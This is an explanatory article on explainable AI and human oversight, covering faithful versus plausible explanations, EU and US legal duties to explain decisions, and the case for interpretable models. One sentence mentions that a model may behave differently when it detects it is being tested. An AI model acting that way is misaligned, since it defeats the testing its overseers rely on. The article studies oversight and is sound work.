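# Explainable AI and human oversight: what explanations of a model's decisions reveal

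## What an explanation of a model's decision is and what oversight asks of it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show why a machine-learning system produced a given output. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts in the United States use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Few of the people who answer for those decisions can follow the calculation behind them. Research on the problem is older, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates its rise as an organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set up a programme to fund explanation methods and the European Union adopted a data protection law that included provisions on automated decisions.

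Much of the demand for explanations comes from human oversight, the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong, by correcting one output, halting the process or retraining the model. Explanations help with monitoring, as do logs, error rates and confidence estimates.

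In this field, an explanation is anything a person receives as the reason for a model's output, such as a picture, a set of scores or a paragraph of text. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produced the output. An explanation can match the mechanism closely, loosely or not at all.

### Why having every number is not enough

A neural network that scores loan applications receives data about each applicant as numbers. Each item of data, such as income, is called an input feature. The network consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. If income enters as 0.6 and debt as 0.5, and the unit's weights for them are 2 and −1, the total is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7. This total is the unit's activation. The next layer takes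 the activations as its inputs, and the last layer produces the score.

Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the scores on past cases come close to the known outcomes. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ for every applicant.

Anyone with a model's file can read all of its adjustable numbers, but this does surprisingly little to explain the model's decisions. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that researchers had a complete description of their trained networks and still could not say how one of them told a cat from a dog. They attributed this to the difficulty of compressing a network into a short description. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short list for the board game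 Go. Networks that classify photographs were hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand than the originals.

Researchers have since learned to read some fragments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model (a network that produces text), to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activity that they associated with Texas appeared before the model answered Austin. When they replaced it with a pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence about one step of one answer, but it took a great deal of human work for each question, and a model in public use handles billions of questions.

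### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a bank's model uses only the applicant's postcode. It approves everyone in the North district and refuses everyone in the South. Each district has 500 applicants. In the North, 460 earn more than 40,000 a year, and in the South, 460 earn less. The bank tells applicants that the model approves people who earn more than 40,000.

That explanation correctly predicts the model's decision for 920 of 1,000 applicants, but it is false because the model does not use income. A low earner from the South who believes it might find a better-paid job, reapply and be refused again.

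The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The bank's explanation is highly plausible, because lenders are supposed to care about income, but it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this combination might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but wrong account of why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend.

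The rate at which an explanation's predictions match the model's is called fidelity, and it is easy to confuse with faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. In their proof, two input features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation claims that it outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The model and the explanation agree on every case that occurs. Only a test that breaks the correlation, by changing x₁ while holding x₂ fixed, can expose the difference. For the bank, that means changing the income on a file while keeping the postcode the same.

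The bank's explanation conceals a computation the model performed, but an explanation can also describe one that never took place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, an explanation that names race may predict such a model's outputs fairly well, even though the model does not use race.

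Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested on people explanations that conceal what a model uses. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote it as readable if-then rules so that they could show it directly to some participants. Forty-one law students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes. One explanation left out race and gender and put in prior jailings and missed court dates, which the model did not use. It matched the model's predictions 98.2% of the time, and 88% of those who saw it said yes. Another explanation, which did mention race and gender, matched 98.9% of the time, and 10% of those who saw it said yes. The percentages are rough because only about ten people saw each version, and the researchers had designed the misleading explanation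 to deceive. But the gap is too wide to put down to chance, and the participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation shorter than the mechanism leaves something out. An explanation might be faithful enough for some models, or for some kinds of input. Rudin drew a harsher conclusion from the same fact. If an explanation is wrong for a tenth of cases and nobody knows which tenth, nobody can rely on it for any of them. The loan example supports her on one point, because the 80 applicants whose decisions the income explanation gets wrong are the well-paid southerners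 and the low-paid northerners, and theirs are the cases that would reveal what the model does.

Measuring how faithful an explanation is remains an unsolved problem. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the written reasoning of language models, notes that there is no consensus definition of faithfulness and tests only the text a model produces.

### Two ways to get an explanation, and two scales

The bank's income story is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a model that people cannot read directly. According to Rudin, people may be unable to read a model because its function is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. Lipton's practical test, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), is whether someone given the input and the model's parameters could work through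 every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies much the same test and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they pass. The postcode rule passes easily, so applicants need a post hoc explanation of it only because the bank does not publish it.

A model's type alone does not show how easy it is to understand. Lipton noted that a linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg add that anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable" has to prove it. Researchers once treated attention scores, which set how heavily a language network weighs each word, as a direct view of the network's reasoning, but experiments in 2019 cast doubt on that.

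Explanations also differ in whether they cover one decision or the whole model. The same lender might refuse one applicant over payment history and another over income, so an accurate explanation of one refusal may not apply to the next. According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, explanations of single decisions suit a person who will review every case, while an explanation of the whole model suits someone who must approve it before it runs unattended.

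### What an overseer needs to know

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) sorts the published reasons for wanting explanations into seven objectives, including debugging a model, complying with regulations and contesting a decision. Five tasks matter most for oversight, and they require different information and often fall to different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as either experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is right, or specialists trained to detect AI failures.

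To catch a wrong output before it does harm, an overseer needs something to compare it with, such as the original data, a confidence estimate or a second opinion. An explanation can help with this even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. For this reason, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also classes tests of whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs as tests of usefulness.

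A systematic fault appears only across many cases. No single refusal in the South looks odd, but a table of refusals by district and income would show that the bank turned down all 40 well-paid southerners. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, warned that such checks depend on data an institution may not hold. For instance, a model can infer age from shopping patterns, and nobody will find out if the institution never recorded age. To repair a fault, an engineer also has to know which input or training data caused it, and for this a faithful account of the whole model is worth the effort.

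A person who contests a decision needs to know the reason for it, stated so that evidence can refute it. Lipton adds that there must be some way to change the outcome if the stated reason proves false. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list three questions that a legally useful explanation might answer: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator can often answer the second question by rerunning the model, without examining its internals. For example, the southern applicant is still refused when the investigator raises the income, but is approved when the investigator substitutes a northern postcode. An investigator cannot use statistics over all applicants to establish blame or innocence in a particular case.

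Assigning responsibility requires facts about people as well as the model. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight built around a drone crash, gives the usual two conditions for responsibility, which are that the person's actions caused the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. An inquiry therefore needs a record of what the overseer saw, which options were open, and the model's inputs and outputs at the time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems keep no such record unless someone designs them to.

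Whether to stop a system depends on how far a fault reaches, how much harm it does, and what would happen without the system in the meantime. Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a radiologist corrects one faulty AI report, while a clinical lead who sees a pattern suspends the tool for the affected patients. An explanation of a single loan refusal may look the same whether the cause is a mistyped income, which justifies correcting that one decision, or a rule that shuts out an entire district, which justifies switching the model off.

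### Four views and five questions

One view is that an overseer must be given the reasons for a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, for example, proposed that an AI system should be able to explain itself wherever the law would require a human decision-maker to do so.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need models simple enough to read. She says that a post hoc explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot, and that a simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one on structured data such as ages and incomes.

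Others think testing matters more than explanation. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, without making claims about what happens inside it.

Many interpretability researchers believe that oversight requires looking inside the network, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. They check their interpretation of the network's activations by altering them and observing the effect on the output. Some, including the speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, now favour a more pragmatic approach based on tasks they can test on today's models.

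Five questions divide these views, and evidence bears on all of them:

1. Do heatmaps and feature scores, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, show what the model computed? If they do not, anyone who wants reasons for each decision has to get them some other way.
2. Do readings of a network's internal activity show its mechanism? The case for looking inside depends on it.
3. Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer? It is the easiest explanation to read, and a model can produce plausible text whatever its mechanism was.
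4. Do people who see explanations catch more errors? If not, even a faithful explanation may be worth less to an overseer than a good test.
5. When does inspection give people control? An overseer may understand a fault perfectly and lack the time or the authority to act on it.

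## The view that an overseer must be given the reasons for a decision

The argument for giving overseers a model's reasons is that without them, overseers may have no good basis for overruling it. For example, a bank's model might judge 90% of loan applicants correctly, while a loan officer working alone judges 80% correctly and the two make their mistakes independently. The model is right and the officer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the officer is right and the model wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the model is right 18 times out of 26, or about 69% of the time. An officer who sees only the model's verdict should therefore defer every time, which means catching none of the model's mistakes.

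Reasons help because they concern the particular case. If the model refused an applicant because of an income of 5,200 and the payslip shows 52,000, the officer has good reason to think this is one of the ten mistakes. Reasons also show whether the model has already taken into account something the officer knows. If an applicant has just paid off a large debt, the officer has grounds to overrule a refusal based on that debt, but not one based on missed payments. A confidence estimate could mark both refusals as doubtful without showing which one the repayment affects.

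Refused applicants have a similar problem, since they can appeal but have nothing to base the appeal on if they don't know the reasons for the decision. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella body of Europe's consumer organisations, argues that people who cannot see how a system reached a decision cannot tell whether it was justified, spot an error or challenge it. The paper quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observed that what people need to see depends on their other rights. For example, they need to see the errors to use a right to correct them, and which factors counted to use a right against discrimination.

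Both halves of the argument depend on faithful explanations. If the bank attributes a refusal to debt when its model used the postcode, the officer will overrule the wrong refusals and the applicant will contest the wrong point. The argument also assumes that people use reasons well, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they do.

### From rule traces to DARPA's programme

Early systems could show the reasons for their decisions fairly easily. MYCIN, a program built by Stanford researchers in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. The program's design almost guaranteed that these explanations were faithful, because it displayed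 the same rules it ran.

William Clancey tried to teach medical students with the rules of the expert system MYCIN and found that they left out the medical reasons behind them. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight but didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor deciding whether to make an exception for a dangerously ill child needs to know that reason. So even a completely accurate record of the rules a system applied may not be enough for an overseer to judge when to overrule it.

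Neural networks have no list of rules that can be printed to explain a decision. DARPA's explainable AI programme funded about a dozen research teams, which worked from 2017 to 2021. It wanted models that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage, without losing accuracy. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding whether to act on a system's recommendation and operators of autonomous vehicles. The programme planned to judge explanations by five measures: how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system, how well they did the task, whether they trusted the system when they should, and whether they could correct it. None directly measured whether an explanation was faithful to how the model made its decision, so a team could in principle do well with explanations that were useful but untrue.

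### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union wrote parts of this view into its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, including systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services, and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in regulated products. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so a bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer. The system remains high-risk even if a loan officer stands between the model and the customer, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

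*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, covers what providers must tell deployers. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The Act does not define "interpret", which could mean two different things. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.7 may need to know that it is the estimated chance of default within a year, which a good manual can explain. Or the officer may need to know why this applicant scored 0.7 and not 0.3, which requires an explanation of the individual case.

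The list of what the manual must contain does not settle whether an overseer must be given reasons. The manual must include accuracy figures and known risks. It must describe any capability of the system to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and include information that helps deployers interpret the output, only "where applicable". A provider whose product has no explanation function could say that there is nothing to describe. The Article requires the instructions to be "correct", so a provider may not misdescribe an explanation tool in the manual, but that requirement does not cover the explanations the tool produces.

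The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closest to listing what an overseer needs. A provider must supply the system so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. When a system is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

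Only one item on that list concerns anything close to explanation. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". "Correctly" describes how the person reads the output, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so an officer who correctly reads a false explanation would seem to satisfy the requirement. "Available" suggests that a provider may use existing methods, whatever their quality.

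The same Article says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. It does not require anyone to measure whether awareness reduces this overreliance, or to check whether the explanations on the screen make it worse.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and, for Annex III systems, tell people that they are subject to the system's use. The Article does not define competence or set a minimum time per case. An officer with full authority to overrule the system but only forty seconds for each file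 might therefore satisfy the wording. Some critics say that this kind of oversight mainly makes a flawed system look acceptable.

Article 86 is the only one of the four provisions that gives the affected person an explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's first proposal for the Act contained no rights for individuals. The commentary welcomed the addition of this right but doubted it would have much practical effect. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right arises when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of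 the "main elements of the decision taken". Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

The postcode bank could answer such a request by writing that its system had rated the applicant a high risk, and that an officer had confirmed the refusal after looking at the applicant's income. All of this could be true. The letter describes the system's role, and income was an element of the officer's decision. But the letter doesn't mention the postcode, which determined the rating. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the letter meets that standard, and none of the four Articles requires an explanation to describe the computation that produced the output.

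Providing the explanation is also difficult in practice because the deployer owes it, while the provider usually holds the model. A bank can pass on only what it has found out itself or received under Article 13. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which a digital rights research institute wrote for the ministry, already gives businesses guidance on answering Article 86 requests.

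### When the duties apply, and who will define them

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of its Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

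Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not defer. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date on its *Article 86* page, whereas its *Article 13* page shows the new dates.

People in the EU already have the right to an explanation on paper, but they may not be able to use it yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that the Article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators named the sections they were postponing and chose not to include this one. The wording supports either reading.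 The applicant's reading respects the date that the legislators kept, but under it deployers would have to give explanations more than a year before providers have to supply the information for them. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved is also postponed, so many people with a claim may not know they have one.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption is from the whole Act, so it appears to cover Article 86 too. A private lender that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe an explanation under the Act.

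Guidance could still define "interpret" and "meaningful". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not, because they cover which systems count as high-risk and, as datalawgy points out in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, not what those systems must do. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover interpretation and oversight. That requirement does not include Article 86, although BEUC had asked for guidelines on it in January 2026 and warned that the right it grants could otherwise become a formality.

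Technical standards are no further along. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its scope seems to have narrowed, since in March the Serbian standards institute ISS described a document on transparency and human oversight (*prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*, 2026), while DIN's abstract mentions only oversight. Until a final text exists, each provider has to decide for itself what an interpretable output is.

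### A credit score that did not match the refusal

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), goes further than the AI Act and has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires one or the person has consented, and the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase promised an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

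The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good.

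CK complained, and an Austrian court made a final ruling that the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had broken the GDPR. According to the CJEU's press release, the company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic behind its profiling nor adequately explained why it could not. The information it had disclosed suggested that she was creditworthy, but its profiling had led to a refusal. The judges who had to enforce the ruling did not know what to order the company to do, so they asked the CJEU for guidance.

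In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the customer is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

The Court reasoned that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Publishing all the weights of a neural network would fail for the same reason. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much a different value in their data would have changed the result. Under that approach, the postcode bank would have to tell the southerners it refused that only a different address would have changed its decision.

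A company that considers the information a trade secret must still submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the arrangement as providing an explanation instead of the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets are an obstacle. Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling.

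The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful, which is stricter than anything in the wording of Article 86. The bank's income explanation would breach the duty, no matter how well it predicts the decisions or how convincing customers find it.

The Court set no test for whether an explanation describes what a company actually applied, and the customer usually cannot check. CK could tell that something was wrong only because a good score accompanied the refusal. Someone earning 30,000 in the bank's southern district would find nothing odd in being told that the model requires 40,000. Companies must also be concise, which forces them to leave things out, and the Court did not specify how much they may omit before the explanation becomes untrue. The Court's suggestion partly solves this problem, because an authority can rerun the model to check a claim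 about how different data would change the result. But a company that reports only the changes it chooses to test could still leave out the one that matters.

The ruling also covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee sign off each one. The Court had partly ruled this out in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions that a person does make, since it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. BEUC argues that courts should read the AI Act and the GDPR alike, because both use the word "meaningful" and both exist so that people can exercise other rights. If courts agree, the "actually applied" standard would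 extend to decisions that people make with a model's help, and the bank's letter about its officer and the applicant's income would no longer be enough.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Stating that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", wording that is close to the European Court's phrase and several decades older.

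The American duty is less demanding in other respects. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it does not have to say what change would have led to approval.

The commentary also shows that one refusal can have several accurate explanations. It accepts two ways of picking the main reasons from a points-based scorecard. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 40, the gaps are 15 and 10, so income comes first. If those who only just passed average 24 and 38, the gaps are 4 and 8, so payment history comes first. Both notices would name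 factors that the lender scored, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things.

With a scorecard, the lender can read how many points the applicant's income contributed. A neural network has no separate points for income, so the lender has to use a post hoc method to estimate how much income mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the regulation, warned in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a model is too complicated to understand. The warning interpreted the existing rule, so the duty does not depend on the warning. In a footnote, the agency added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

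## The view that high-stakes decisions need models simple enough to read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from a doubt close to the American consumer bureau's, that lenders may have no way to check a post hoc explanation of a complicated model. If an explanation gave the same answer as the model for every possible input, the institution could use it in place of the model. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the overseer cannot tell which. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. A readable model needs no approximation, because its calculation is itself the explanation.

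The argument works best against explanations that try to cover a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true without being a substitute for the model, such as the statement that the postcode bank would approve this applicant if they had a northern address.

Rudin replies that statements of this kind do not help an overseer who knows something the model does not. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The score does not take into account how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. A judge would not discover the omission by learning that a different answer to one question would have lowered the score, but would see it by reading the whole formula.

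### How an additive model works

The generalised additive model (GAM) is one of the main types of readable model. It has a separate curve for each input feature. To make a prediction, it adds the height of each curve at the person's value for that feature to a fixed baseline. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) counts scoring systems as members of the same family, so the points-based scorecards that lenders use are a simple case.

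When the output is a probability p, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is the baseline, x₁ is the first feature and f₁ is its curve. The term f₁₂ covers features 1 and 2 together, for cases where the effect of one depends on the other. A person can view it as a coloured grid. The left-hand side is the log-odds, where a total of 0 means a probability of 50%, −1 means 27% and −2 means 12%.

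Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model used 46 features and had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs. Its baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Age adds 0.35 for a patient of 86 and subtracts 0.27 for one under 50, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all the other terms cancel out, the predictions for two feverish patients are:

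| | Aged 86 | Aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age | +0.35 | −0.27 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.847 | −1.467 |
| Predicted risk of death | 30% | 19% |

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could be used to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) But another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

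The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that produced it. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what other faults remained. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The project therefore chose logistic regression.

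Twenty years later, the additive model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone looking at the graphs could see it. With an invented asthma term of -0.2, the 86-year-old in the table would have a predicted risk of 26% if she had asthma. A doctor could set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. Caruana and colleagues also noticed two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve also led them to find that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because normal rates had been recorded as zero.

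An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as low-risk was right about them. Caruana (2017) later made this point in a talk. He described a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and said it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

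People could not get the right answer just by reading the model, though. The asthma term looked wrong only to those who already knew that asthma is dangerous. The records also don't show how many asthmatics would have died without intensive care, so a doctor who changes the term has to guess the right value. Deleting the term may not remove the whole effect either, because training may have assigned some of it to another term, such as chronic lung disease.

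### Three rules against COMPAS

Many people assume that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and her best-known evidence is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
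- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the rule list with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared rule lists built with this setting with COMPAS on ten test sets. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets.

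Short rules are also less prone to clerical error. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison shows that a court need not accept a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best available neural network. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules were also no fairer than COMPAS, since both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones.

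### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin's general argument depends on how many good models a dataset allows. Very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large enough collection of good models will include simple ones.

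Noise in the outcomes is one reason the collection of about equally accurate models may be large. If applicants with identical files repay 80% of the time, no model can be right about them more than 80% of the time, however complicated it is. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) uses noise to explain why simple models often suit such data. A complex model is likely to fit the randomness, so analysts choose simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

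*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noise in real-world outcomes can help simple models match complex ones, but does not help post hoc explanations. A finished model's outputs contain no noise, because the same input always gets the same score. A simple explanation therefore loses accuracy whenever it leaves out a quirk of the model, even though a simple model without that quirk might predict real outcomes just as well.

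Rudin stated the conditions more exactly in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). There must be enough noise, and the simpler type of model must be able to represent the more complex type fairly well. The results in *BAM* (Koike, 2026) fit these conditions. On a diabetes dataset, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and the best additive model 0.832, so the extra complexity added almost nothing. On bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 for a linear model, 100 for a model with one curve per feature and 49 for a model that also had pairwise terms.

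If many models are equally good, an applicant can reasonably ask why the bank chose the one that refused her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation. Generalized additive models (GAMs) have the same problem. Chang, Tan and colleagues found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) that different training methods can produce equally accurate GAMs that contradict each other. By reading the bank's model, the applicant could learn why it refused her, but not whether an equally good model would have approved her.

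### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

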